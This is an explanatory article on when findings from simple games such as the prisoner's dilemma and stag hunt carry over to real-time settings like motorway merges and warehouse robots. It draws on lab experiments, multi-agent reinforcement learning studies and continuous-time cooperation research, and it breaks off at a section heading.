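# Generalising findings from simple games to complex real-time settings with people and AI systems

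## Simple games, real-time settings and the problem of carrying findings over

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations, called games, in which each party's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have learned much of what they know about cooperation from very small games. The experimenter fixes the payoffs beforehand, and a few players choose between two or three options, either all at once or in turns. People then use the results to predict what will happen in a quite different setting, called the target setting, such as a road or a warehouse where staff work beside robots. A result has external validity to the extent that it holds outside the study that produced it. External validity is hard to judge in advance when people and AI systems in the target setting act continuously, see only part of the situation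 and respond to one another.

### Three small games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the following payoffs in his computer tournaments around 1980, with the row player's payoff listed first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
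| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A table like this, with a payoff for each player under every combination of choices, is a payoff matrix. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The definition of the game usually also requires that mutual cooperation give each player more than taking turns exploiting each other. It does here, since alternating between 5 and 0 averages 2.5 a round.

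In the stag hunt, the difficulty is uncertainty about what the partner will do. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. There are then two Nash equilibria in which the hunters make the same choice, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. A hunter who is certain the partner will hunt stag gains nothing by cheating, but with these numbers a hunter must be more than 75% sure of the partner for the stag to be the better choice.

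The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, used a typical version, in which four players each start with £10 and simultaneously decide how much to put into a common fund. The experimenters double the fund and split it equally among the four. Each pound contributed returns 50p to every player, so the giver loses 50p but the group gains a pound. If everyone gives everything, each leaves with £20. If one player keeps the £10 while the other three give all of theirs, that player leaves with £25 and the others with £15 each. In general, a player who starts with *e* and gives *g* ends with *e* − *g* + *βG*, where *G* is the total contributed to the fund and *β* is each player's return per pound. Individual and group interests conflict whenever *β* is below 1 but *β* times the number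 of players is above 1.

All three games are social dilemmas because either what benefits the individual leaves the group worse off, or cooperating is risky unless others cooperate too.

### From a table to a moving world

A payoff matrix cannot represent speed, distance or a change of mind partway through, so researchers model these with a Markov game. At each moment the world is in some state *s*. Every agent picks an action, the joint action *a* moves the world to a new state *s′* with probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and agent *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ(*s*, *a*). A policy is a rule that tells an agent what to do in each state. The repeated prisoner's dilemma can be written as a small Markov game whose state records what both players did last round, and "copy the other player's last move" is then a complete policy. In a larger world, cooperation is a property of a whole policy rather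 than a single action. The game is a sequential social dilemma if the cooperative and selfish policies, played against each other, yield the payoffs of a social dilemma.

The rewards come from a reward function, a numerical statement of what an agent is trying to achieve. In a laboratory game the experimenter writes this function, but outside the laboratory nobody has put people's aims into numbers. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover those aims from observed behaviour by looking for a reward function under which that behaviour would have been a sensible choice. A driver who brakes early for every gap presumably puts some weight on safety, although several reward functions can usually explain the same braking.

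Now suppose that a person is driving in the inside lane of a busy motorway while an automated car comes down the slip road, towards the point where its own lane ends. They have a few seconds. On paper this is a two-by-two game in which each side either gives way or presses on. The road adds a good deal to that table:

- Time is continuous. Neither side makes a single choice. Both adjust speed and position the whole way, and each adjustment is something the other can react to before the manoeuvre is over.
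- There are many possible actions. The driver can open half a gap, or open one and then close it.
- Information is partial. The driver may not have seen the automated car, and its software cannot know whether she is in a hurry.
- Partners change. At the next junction both will meet somebody else.
- The two sides communicate, with indicators and headlights but also through movement itself. Edging towards the line is an action and a message.
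- Nobody has written down the stakes. A few seconds' delay, a small chance of a serious crash and the irritation of letting someone push in do not come on a common scale.

The payoff table for the merge could be a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or some other game, depending on those unwritten stakes.

### Where the question came from

Axelrod wanted to know how to play the prisoner's dilemma well when the same two players meet many times. He invited people to submit computer programs and had every program play every other, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The first tournament drew 14 entries and the second 63. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Axelrod concluded that, in general, players should never defect first, retaliate when the other side defects, forgive afterwards, not try to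 outscore their partner, and be simple enough to understand.

The advice spread widely, though it rested on only two tournament runs. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recovered the original code of the second tournament's entries and ran the contest 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs. An entry by Otto Borufsen, which most accounts of the tournaments overlook, won about 31%, so different random numbers could well have produced a different winner in Axelrod's original run.

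Economists came to the problem from experiments on people. In Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, the starting point is a model in which a person's utility has a moral part and a wealth part:

*U*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*)

Here *a* is the action, *v* the stakes, *n* the strength of the social norm against the action, and *s* how closely others are watching. If the laboratory and the target setting differ in *v*, *n* or *s*, the model gives at least the likely direction in which behaviour will differ. Levitt and List name five factors that matter besides the monetary calculation: moral considerations, scrutiny, context, self-selection and the size of the stakes. They also point to the artificial limits that experiments put on choices and time.

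Much of Levitt and List's evidence comes from the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other receives the result. In one experiment, 22 of 48 people gave away at least $3 of $10 under ordinary conditions, but only 12 of 77 did so when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. Levitt and List note that two other studies cast doubt on this result. In another study, raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median gift from 40% to 20% of the money, but in a different one, raising it from $10 to $40 made no visible difference. Players give little when they may also take money from the other person, which suggests that some of the usual generosity occurs because giving nothing is the meanest option available.

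Even a small piece of context, such as a game's name, can change how people play. Defection in a prisoner's dilemma varies widely depending on whether the experimenter calls it the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game. In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) built features of a real charity collection into a dictator game, and play in it became a much better predictor of what the same people gave to the collector. Self-selection can bias results in either direction. Student volunteers may be unusually keen to please an experimenter, but Costa Rican chief executives proved considerably more trusting than Costa Rican students in the same game. A laboratory session lasts about an hour, which may be too short to show whether an effect persists. In one study of real paid work, the extra effort prompted by a generous wage disappeared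 after the first few hours.

Levitt and List had markets and charities in mind, and their list doesn't cover partners who adjust to each other from moment to moment or partners that are machines. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) discusses both. It is a research agenda for building AI systems that can cooperate with people and with each other. One of its two opening examples is a car that needs to cross several busy lanes of traffic. Another driver would make room if the first car could commit to moving on and not settling in front. The agenda also cites reports that automated cars which did well among other automated cars had struggled with assertive human drivers, even those who only inched forward at a junction. Dafoe and colleagues also complained that machine learning researchers had put much of their effort into games of pure conflict, such as chess,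 Go and two-player poker, in which the players have no reason to cooperate.

### Four kinds of finding

Whether a result carries over depends partly on what kind of result it is. A level is a quantity, such as "60% of players cooperate". An effect is a change in behaviour when something else changes, such as "repetition raises cooperation". A mechanism is the reason for an effect, such as "people cooperate because they fear retaliation". A ranking orders agents, as in "agent A cooperates more than agent B".

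A 2005 experiment shows how the first three fit together. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had students play prisoner's dilemmas in which a random draw after each round decided whether the game went on. Players cooperated 9% of the time in one-round games and 38% of the time when the chance of another round was three in four. Those percentages are levels, and the gap between them is an effect. A three-in-four chance of continuing means four rounds on average, so the gap might arise simply because people cooperate more in longer games. Dal Bó therefore also ran games with a fixed, announced number of rounds, matched to the average length of the open-ended ones. Cooperation fell to about the one-round level in the last round of the fixed games, when nobody could retaliate. It was also lower from the first round than in open-ended games of the same expected length. This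 points to the prospect of retaliation as a cause of the gap, in addition to any effect of length.

Suppose each player will defect for ever once the other has defected, and *δ* is the chance of another round. Under Axelrod's payoffs, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) on average. Defecting now brings 5, then 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation is therefore at least as good as defection when *δ* is at least one half. Dal Bó used two other payoff matrices, for which the same calculation gives thresholds of about 0.54 and 0.45, and ran both with *δ* at exactly one half. Both players cooperated in fewer than 3% of outcomes under the matrix with the higher threshold, and in almost 19% under the other. Fear of retaliation thus accounts well for where cooperation appears, but it is a poor guide to how much there will be, since mutual cooperation was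 uncommon even under the matrix with the lower threshold.

The effect has held up across many experiments. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from studies of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They found that the prospect of further rounds affects cooperation, and that participants are more likely to cooperate when theory allows cooperation as an equilibrium.

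Levels are much more fragile. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, write behaviour as *Y* = *f*(*X*₁, *X*₂, …, *X*ₙ), where *X*₁ is what the experimenter varies and the other terms are everything else that matters, including scrutiny, stakes and who the players are. A change in any of these terms can shift the level of *Y*. The exact size of an effect carries over only if the influence of *X*₁ is linear and separable from that of the other terms. The direction carries over under much weaker conditions, namely that *Y* keeps moving the same way as *X*₁ increases and that the other terms don't reverse the relationship. As an invented example, if being watched in the lab adds 20 percentage points to cooperation in both short and long games, the measured levels will be 20 points too high for settings where nobody is watching, but the finding that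 long games bring more cooperation will still be correct.

Replacing a human partner with a computer can change the size of an effect without changing its direction. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment in which people played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against computer opponents, first-round cooperation rose from 9.5% when the chance of another round was 0.1 to 76% when it was 0.7. Cooperation also rises with the chance of another round in games between people, but much less, so a prediction based on those games would have greatly underestimated the effect.

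The direction of an effect does sometimes reverse between the laboratory and the field. In the laboratory, sealed-bid auctions raised more money than Dutch auctions, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it, but a field study found the opposite. Kessler and Vesterlund attribute the reversal to how fast the price fell, which was roughly 1 or 2% of its maximum every second in the laboratory and about 5% a day in the field. Later experimenters could produce either ranking in the laboratory by varying the speed. Kessler and Vesterlund take such cases as evidence that the original experiment left out a feature of the decision, and they know of no case in which a commonly cited difference, such as scrutiny or stakes, reversed an effect. This is a fair defence of laboratories, but it is less reassuring for anyone interested in a real-time setting, because such settings differ from simple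 games precisely in pace and information.

Knowing the mechanism helps here because one can check its conditions. Retaliation requires the other side to notice a defection, recognise who did it and meet them again. At the motorway merge, the driver and the automated car will probably never meet again, so the finding that repetition raises cooperation, though sound, should barely apply to them. However, if every car of that make runs the same software and drivers can recognise the make, a driver who has learned that these cars always give way is in effect meeting the same partner again, and the finding may apply.

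Rankings should be generalised more cautiously than effects. A new setting changes the behaviour of both agents, and their order reverses if the change favours the weaker one by more than the gap between them. In the re-runs of Axelrod's tournament, tit for tat averaged 2.878 points a round and Borufsen's program 2.861, a gap of only 0.017. Knight and colleagues then added a 1% chance that any move would be flipped. Average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, several mid-ranked entries rose to the top, and Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of tit for tat. In a field of 272 programs with no errors, Borufsen's program was the best of the original entries but came sixteenth overall.

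## Checking that the complex setting contains the same game

A finding about the prisoner's dilemma is relevant to a warehouse or a motorway only if the people and machines there face something like a prisoner's dilemma. A verbal description rarely settles whether they do, as the motorway merge showed. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) proposed measuring it. They ran whole policies against each other in simulated worlds, recorded each policy's payoff and tested whether the resulting table, called an empirical payoff matrix, described a social dilemma. Researchers still use this method, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) stresses that the dilemma is measured over a finite set of trained policies rather than assumed.

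### The procedure

The test needs four payoffs. *R* is what each player earns when both cooperate, and *P* is what each earns when both defect. When only one cooperates, the cooperator earns *S* and the defector earns *T*.

1. Choose a measure of how cooperatively a policy behaves, such as how often it attacks the other player.
2. Set two thresholds on that measure. Policies beyond one count as cooperative, policies beyond the other count as defecting, and those in between drop out.
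3. Draw policies from both groups and run every pairing from the same starting state, adding up each player's rewards.
4. Repeat with fresh draws until the averages settle, and enter them in the matrix.
5. Check that *R* > *P*, *R* > *S* and 2*R* > *T* + *S*, and that either *T* > *R* or *P* > *S*.

A player's total for a run is *V* = E[Σ *γ*ᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)], where E is the average over chance events. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

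The first three inequalities require mutual cooperation to be better than mutual defection, being exploited, and taking turns exploiting each other. The last condition gives players a reason to defect. Leibo and colleagues call *T* > *R* greed, because a player gains more by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating, and *P* > *S* fear, because a player facing a defector does better by defecting too. The prisoner's dilemma has both, the stag hunt has only fear, and chicken has only greed. In chicken, two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst outcome for both.

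In an invented example, two robots fetch parcels in a warehouse. A policy counts as cooperative if the robot backs up to let the other through in more than 70% of encounters, and as selfish if it does so in less than 30%. The table gives parcels per hour for each robot.

| | Narrow aisles | Wide aisles |
|---|---|---|
| *R*: both cooperative | 40 | 40 |
| *P*: both selfish | 25 | 25 |
| *S*: cooperative robot facing a selfish one | 15 | 30 |
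| *T*: selfish robot facing a cooperative one | 50 | 38 |

The warehouse with narrow aisles passes the check. 40 is more than both 25 and 15, twice 40 is more than 50 + 15, and both greed (50 > 40) and fear (25 > 15) are present, so the robots face a prisoner's dilemma. With wide aisles the first three inequalities still hold, but a robot does better by giving way whatever the other one does, so it has no reason to defect. An observer would see polite robots in both buildings, but findings about how to sustain cooperation would not apply to the second, because the robots there have no temptation to overcome.

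Small changes in the numbers can change which game the setting contains. If *T* were 70 in the narrow aisles, the robots would do best by taking turns being selfish, and the third inequality would fail. In the wide aisles, an error of three parcels in *T* would change the result from a harmless situation to chicken. Anyone who runs the check therefore needs to report the sampling error along with the averages.

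### Two worlds with the same matrix

Leibo and colleagues tried the method on two games. In Gathering, two players collect apples worth one point each and can fire a beam at each other. Hits earn no points, but two of them remove the other player for a while, which leaves the apples to the shooter. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture gives a larger reward if both are nearby. The agents in both games used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by their own rewards, and each treated the other as part of its surroundings.

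Agents in Gathering fired more when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer. Leibo and colleagues used policies from the peaceful conditions as cooperators and policies from the aggressive ones as defectors. Most of the settings that satisfied the inequalities were prisoner's dilemmas. In Wolfpack they found prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of chicken, depending on the bonus for hunting together and how close the second wolf had to be.

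Both worlds can therefore yield a prisoner's dilemma, but when Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, defection went up in Gathering and down in Wolfpack. They explain that hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, whereas hunting as a pair takes more skill than hunting alone, so extra capacity helps agents learn to defect in Gathering and to cooperate in Wolfpack. The matrix doesn't show this difference because it gives the payoffs of policies that agents already have and leaves out how hard those policies were to learn.

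### Building a known game into a world

Designers can also start from a payoff matrix and build a world around it. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a suite of simulated worlds for testing how trained agents cope with unfamiliar partners. Several of these worlds, including a prisoner's dilemma and a game of chicken, have names ending in "in the Matrix". *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes in full how these worlds implement the matrix.

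Players walk around a map and pick up items, each of which stands for one choice in the underlying matrix. When one player hits another with an "interaction beam", both receive payoffs that depend on the items they hold. A player holding *ρ*ᵢ items of type *i* puts weight *v*ᵢ = *ρ*ᵢ / Σ*ρ*ⱼ on that choice, and each player receives the average payoff they would get if both chose at random using their own weights. Everyone starts with one item of each type. Suppose the matrix is the one from Axelrod's tournaments, and one player picks up two more "cooperate" items while the other picks up two more "defect" items. Their weights on cooperation are then 3/4 and 1/4. The more cooperative player receives (3/4 × 1/4 × 3) + (1/4 × 1/4 × 5) + (1/4 × 3/4 × 1), or about 1.06, and the other receives about 3.56.

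This design makes cooperation a matter of degree and means that commitment takes time. Because of the starting items, a player needs nine pick-ups of one type to put even 91% of the weight on it. Players see only their own inventory, but they can watch what a partner is walking towards and change course. In the two-player version, both players leave the game for 5 steps after an interaction and then start again, so trained agents usually interact more than 50 times in an episode. In the eight-player version, the two who interacted leave for 50 steps, and players can choose whom to approach.

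The designer controls the payoffs of a single meeting, but the return from a whole episode also depends on how long a policy spends collecting, how many meetings it gets and whom it meets. A selfish policy that everyone learns to avoid may earn little, even though the payoff matrix favours selfishness in each meeting. So even when the rules contain a prisoner's dilemma, researchers still have to run the policies and measure what they earn.

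### A stag hunt on a grid

Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, tested how far behaviour can vary when the designed payoffs stay the same. Their world is a five-by-five grid with two agents, one stag and two plants. If both agents stand on the stag's cell together, each gets 25. An agent who steps onto a plant gets 2, and one who reaches the stag alone gets −1. An agent that receives any of these rewards is frozen until the other receives one too, and then the episode ends. Both agents can see the whole grid.

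Yasir and colleagues varied whether the agents started in fixed or random places, whether the stag did, and whether the stag moved towards the nearest agent or at random. This gave eight variants. They trained a pair of agents five times in each, for 1,000 rounds of 4,000 time steps.

In five variants the agents learned to hunt, though not every time, since their combined reward stayed below the 50 that constant hunting would bring. In the other three they foraged almost exclusively, for a combined reward of about 4. The stag moved at random in all three. Yasir and colleagues attribute the difference to complexity, meaning the amount of randomness, but more randomness didn't always mean less hunting. Agents failed to learn to hunt when only the stag's movement was random, but succeeded when its starting place was random too.

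Yasir and colleagues searched for better learning settings in the three difficult variants and then extended training to 12,000 rounds, but the agents still foraged. The agents did learn to hunt when training began with 500 practice rounds in which plants gave no reward and every step carried a small penalty. They kept hunting much of the time after the normal rewards returned.

Each difficult variant now had two kinds of policy, one with the practice period and one without. Yasir and colleagues played them against each other for 5,000 episodes to obtain empirical payoff matrices, and all three matrices were stag hunts. The check therefore identified the incentives correctly, but anyone who used it to predict that agents would hunt would have been wrong in all three variants.

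### Was foraging the risk-dominant choice?

Yasir and colleagues say that the agents settled on the risk-dominant equilibrium of the stag hunt. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced the term "risk-dominant". Roughly, when a game has two equilibria, the risk-dominant one is the better choice for a player who is unsure what the other will do. It can differ from the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which gives every player the highest payoff.

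There is good reason to expect learners to end up at a risk-dominant equilibrium. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) cites earlier results in which simple learners who occasionally act at random can end up there in a stag hunt, even though the other equilibrium has a higher payoff. The outcome depends on how much a player loses when the partner deviates.

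But on this grid the risk-dominant choice is to hunt. If the partner hunts with probability *p*, hunting earns 25*p* − (1 − *p*) = 26*p* − 1 on average and foraging earns 2, so hunting is better whenever *p* is above 3/26, or about 12%. Against a partner who tosses a coin, hunting earns 12 on average. Harsanyi and Selten's comparison multiplies the two players' losses from leaving each equilibrium while the other player stays. Each player loses 23 by leaving mutual hunting and 3 by leaving mutual foraging, so the products are 529 and 9, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, hunting stag is better only if the partner does so with probability above 75%, so hunting hare is risk-dominant there.

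Yasir and colleagues describe a different property. They call foraging risk-dominant because it minimises the risk from a partner who does not cooperate, and its worst result is indeed 2 rather than −1. A player who cared only about the worst case would forage, but Harsanyi and Selten's test also counts what the player gives up by doing so.

The designed payoffs might not be the ones the agents faced, so the table repeats the calculation on the measured matrices, using the first player's returns. "Hunter" means a policy that had the practice period. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of hunters among partners above which being a hunter yields a higher return.

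| What was random | Hunter meets hunter | Hunter meets forager | Forager meets hunter | Forager meets forager | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag's movement | 15.29 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 10% |
| Stag's movement, agents' starts | 10.76 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 14% |
| Everything | 8.38 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 19% |

The second player's returns give 12%, 13% and 19%, all far below one half. Hunting is therefore risk-dominant in the measured games too, so risk dominance does not explain why the agents forage.

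The most likely explanation is that hunting was hard to learn. Plants don't move, so a wandering agent will soon step on one. A hunt requires both agents to reach a moving target at the same moment, and an agent that arrives early gets −1. Early in training, a partner may often head for the stag but rarely arrive in time. If both agents always tried to hunt but only one attempt in ten succeeded, and each failure earned −1, hunting would earn 1.6 on average, which is still less than foraging. The 12% threshold applies only to a partner who can hunt, which untrained agents don't have.

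Two results from the same experiments support this reading. The practice period removed the reward for foraging temporarily, and agents that had learned to hunt by the time it ended mostly kept hunting afterwards, so the difficulty lay in learning to hunt in the first place. Yasir and colleagues also trained a single controller that moved both agents and maximised their combined reward. This controller had no partner to distrust, yet it failed to hunt in the same three variants, and some of its runs went badly even in the variant with no randomness.

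Delay probably played a part, because every extra step in a slow hunt is a chance to stumble onto a plant or reach the stag alone. Discounting probably wasn't the reason. With the discount factor of 0.99 per step that Yasir and colleagues used, a reward of 25 has to arrive about 250 steps later than a reward of 2 before the two are worth the same, which is a very long time on a grid of 25 cells.

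The learning method can also determine the outcome. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports that, in a different stag hunt played over time, changing only the agents' aversion to risk moved the team's return from about 60, with both hunting the stag, to about 20, with both going for the hare. When the experimenters made a partner unreliable, the hunters' returns fell sharply, while the cautious agents lost little. Applying a stag hunt finding to another setting therefore requires knowing the payoff matrix, how the agents in that setting learned, and how often they succeed when both try to cooperate.

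### Where the check goes wrong

The choice of policies can change the game even when the environment stays the same. In ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, a policy that always cooperates and one that always defects produce totals of *R* = 30, *P* = 10, *S* = 0 and *T* = 50, which is again a prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat also cooperates every time with a cooperator, but it retaliates against a defector. Using it as the cooperative policy leaves *R* and *P* the same, raises *S* to 9 and lowers *T* to 14. Defecting against a cooperator now earns less than cooperating, and the matrix is a stag hunt. A researcher should therefore fill the two groups with policies like those in the target setting, including any that retaliate.

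The payoff matrix also depends on how skilled the hunters are. When two hunters met in the most random grid, they earned about 8.4 each, whereas a perfect pair would have earned 25 each. They hunted successfully in only about 28% of episodes, assuming the rest ended in foraging. Better hunters would have lowered the threshold for cooperation.

Setting thresholds also requires judgement, because most real behaviour may lie in the middle range that the procedure discards. A sensible precaution is to move the thresholds and see whether the game changes. In practice, researchers often don't use thresholds at all. Leibo and colleagues instead sorted policies by their training conditions, and Yasir and colleagues by whether the agents had had the practice period. Such labels are convenient, but they are based on a policy's history, and the policy may behave differently with a new partner.

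A two-by-two table is too small for a game with more than two players, so researchers usually use a Schelling diagram instead. It plots the average return of a cooperator, *C*(*x*), and of a defector, *D*(*x*), against the number *x* of other players who cooperate. Greed means that *D* is above *C* when nearly everyone else cooperates, and fear means that *D* is above *C* when hardly anyone else does.

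In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) drew these diagrams for teams of five agents, each a large language model that chooses actions in a game. In OpenCleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. In OpenHarvest, apples grow back only while other apples remain nearby. Every agent in this test ran on GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, and was prompted to care either about the whole group or only about its own score. In OpenHarvest, an agent scored more by defecting however many others cooperated, so the game had both greed and fear. OpenCleanup had greed but no fear, since a lone cleaner scored more than any agent did when all five were selfish.

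The difference fits what happened when Guo and colleagues put five different models in one team. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning the river while two of the others almost stopped, although it earned far less than in a team of its own copies. In OpenHarvest, it stopped leaving apples to regrow because the others ate them. This is modest support for the diagrams as a guide to behaviour, because the diagrams came from a different model and the experiments used only three random configurations of each game. Each game's hidden rules can take more than 57 million forms, and some of those may not be the same kind of dilemma.

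An experimenter cannot store a person's policy and replay it against thousands of partners; *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) instead works from the recorded behaviour of groups of people. Its main analysis uses a regression to test whether a person's cooperation is negatively related to their own payoff and positively related to the group's welfare. This suits a target setting with plenty of recorded behaviour. It is weaker evidence about incentives than a controlled pairing, since skilled players may both contribute more and earn more, which would hide the payoff they lose by contributing.

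Players with different payoffs need separate payoff tables. The standard procedure assumes that *R*, *P*, *S* and *T* are the same for both players, which is unlikely for a driver and an automated car. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) states the conditions separately for each player and requires both to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and to being exploited. In the motorway case, a researcher would also have to assign weights to the driver's unwritten stakes before computing any matrix, and those weights may determine which game the matrix represents.

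Finally, payoffs change with the state of the setting. Under Leibo and colleagues' definition, the inequalities need to hold from only at least one starting state, so a setting can qualify as a sequential social dilemma and still be harmless most of the time. With 200 metres of slip road left, the automated car can drop back easily, and neither side gains much by pressing on. With 20 metres left, the vehicles will collide if both press on, and the game is closer to chicken. A researcher with a traffic simulator can restart the merge at each of these points and compute the payoff matrix. A finding about the prisoner's dilemma could then apply only to the stretches of road where the matrix is a prisoner's dilemma.

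## How the pace of interaction changes human cooperation

People can behave differently in a real-time setting than in a laboratory game with the same payoffs, because they can respond to each other within a second instead of waiting for the next round. In the early 1990s, for example, a computer system let airlines change their fares quickly and monitor their rivals' fares. According to the US Department of Justice, this helped them keep prices high, costing consumers up to $2 billion. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) tested whether speed encourages cooperation by varying only how often people could act in a prisoner's dilemma with fixed payoffs.

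### A prisoner's dilemma in continuous time

Friedman and Oprea paired students at random for 60-second games. In the continuous condition, players could switch between cooperating and defecting whenever they liked. They saw their partner's current choice on the screen, and their earnings built up at a rate that depended on both players' current choices. Other students played the minute in eight 7.5-second subperiods. They saw their partner's choice only at the end of each subperiod, and only the last choice in it counted. In the one-shot condition, players saw their partner's choice only after the minute ended.

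Each student played 32 of these games, with a new random partner each time. In the notation from the payoff check, *R* was always 10 and *S* was always 0. *T* was either 14 or 18 and *P* was either 4 or 8, which gives four variants. For games 13 to 32, the table shows the median share of the minute that pairs spent in mutual cooperation.

| *T* | *P* | Continuous | Eight subperiods | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
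| 14 | 4 | 93.1% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89.0% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All variants | | 89.3% | 25% | 0% |

The payoffs strongly affected cooperation with eight subperiods but had only a slight effect in continuous play. Average cooperation was nearly 80% in continuous play and about 30% with eight subperiods. These averages are less extreme than the medians because a minority of pairs behaved very differently from the rest.

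The computer chose everyone's starting action at random, so only a quarter of pairs began with both players cooperating. Of the other pairs, 95% eventually reached mutual cooperation, and the median pair took 2.9 seconds. Usually one player switched to cooperation and the other followed. Most pairs then cooperated until the last few seconds. If one player defected before then, the partner typically defected 0.62 seconds later. When this happened more than ten seconds before the end, the first defector went back to cooperating in 82% of cases. A few defections looked like slips that the player corrected almost at once, which is a reason to be careful when inferring preferences from choices made under time pressure.

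### Why a fast reply protects cooperation

Suppose your partner will cooperate to the end unless you defect, and will answer a defection after *d* seconds by defecting for the rest of the game. With *L* seconds left, you earn *RL* if you keep cooperating. If you defect now, you earn *T* per second until the partner answers and *P* per second after that, or *Td* + *P*(*L* − *d*) in total. Defecting is better when

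*L* < *d*(*T* − *P*)/(*R* − *P*) = *d*(1 + (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *P*)).

In the mildest of the four variants (*T* = 14, *R* = 10 and *P* = 4), a player whose partner responds after one second gains from defecting only in the last 1.7 seconds. If the partner has to wait 7.5 seconds to respond, that window grows to the last 12.5 seconds.

The next table compares the formula's results for all four variants with the times when the median pair stopped cooperating. The figures are in seconds before the end, and 60 means cooperation never started.

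| *T*, *P* | Formula, 0.62-second delay | Observed, continuous | Formula, 7.5-second delay | Observed, eight subperiods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 18, 4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| 14, 8 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 22.5 | 60 |
| 18, 8 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 37.5 | 60 |

The formula is accurate to within about 0.6 seconds for continuous play. With eight subperiods, it predicts too much cooperation, especially when *P* is 8, because it assumes a partner who never defects first. If you expect your partner to defect 12.5 seconds before the end, you will want to defect even earlier, and your partner can reason the same way about you.

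Whether this race to defect starts depends on how much a player loses by staying out of it. Someone who cooperates until the partner defects, and then responds after *d* seconds, loses (*T* − *R* + *P* − *S*)*d* compared with a perfectly timed defection, however late the partner defects. In the mildest variant, this loss is less than 1% of the payoff from a full minute of cooperation when the delay is 0.62 seconds, but 10% when the delay is 7.5 seconds. In the harshest variant, the losses are about 1.7% and 20%. A player who defects much too early loses *R* − *P* for nearly every second of cooperation given up, which is far more than a player who can respond quickly loses by waiting.

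Friedman and Oprea used this reasoning to predict how long pairs would cooperate. They assumed that players tolerate small losses and that their planned stopping times are spread evenly over the last part of the game. If *S* is 0, the median pair should then cooperate for a share 1 − √2·*τT*/(*R* − *P*) of the minute, where *τ* is the delay as a fraction of the minute. With *T* = 18 and *P* = 4, the predicted share is 93% for one-second subperiods, 72% for four seconds, 47% for 7.5 seconds and zero for 15 seconds.

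They then ran new sessions with those payoffs, dividing the minute into 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 or 60 subperiods. Cooperation failed to develop with two or four. With more subperiods, it rose almost linearly as they became shorter, and came close to the continuous level when they lasted one second. Every student in these sessions played at every pace, so differences between people cannot explain the result. The theory leaves out many possible strategies, and Friedman and Oprea acknowledge that other equilibria would give different predictions, but it did predict the results before they collected the data.

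Predictions for a target setting should depend on how long this final stretch is compared with the whole encounter. Suppose a driver at the motorway merge takes a second to respond, and the payoffs are like those of the harshest variant. The driver would then gain by defecting in the last five seconds, which may be the entire merge. The 90% figure would be a bad prediction there, even though the drivers act in continuous time.

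### Fixed and random endings

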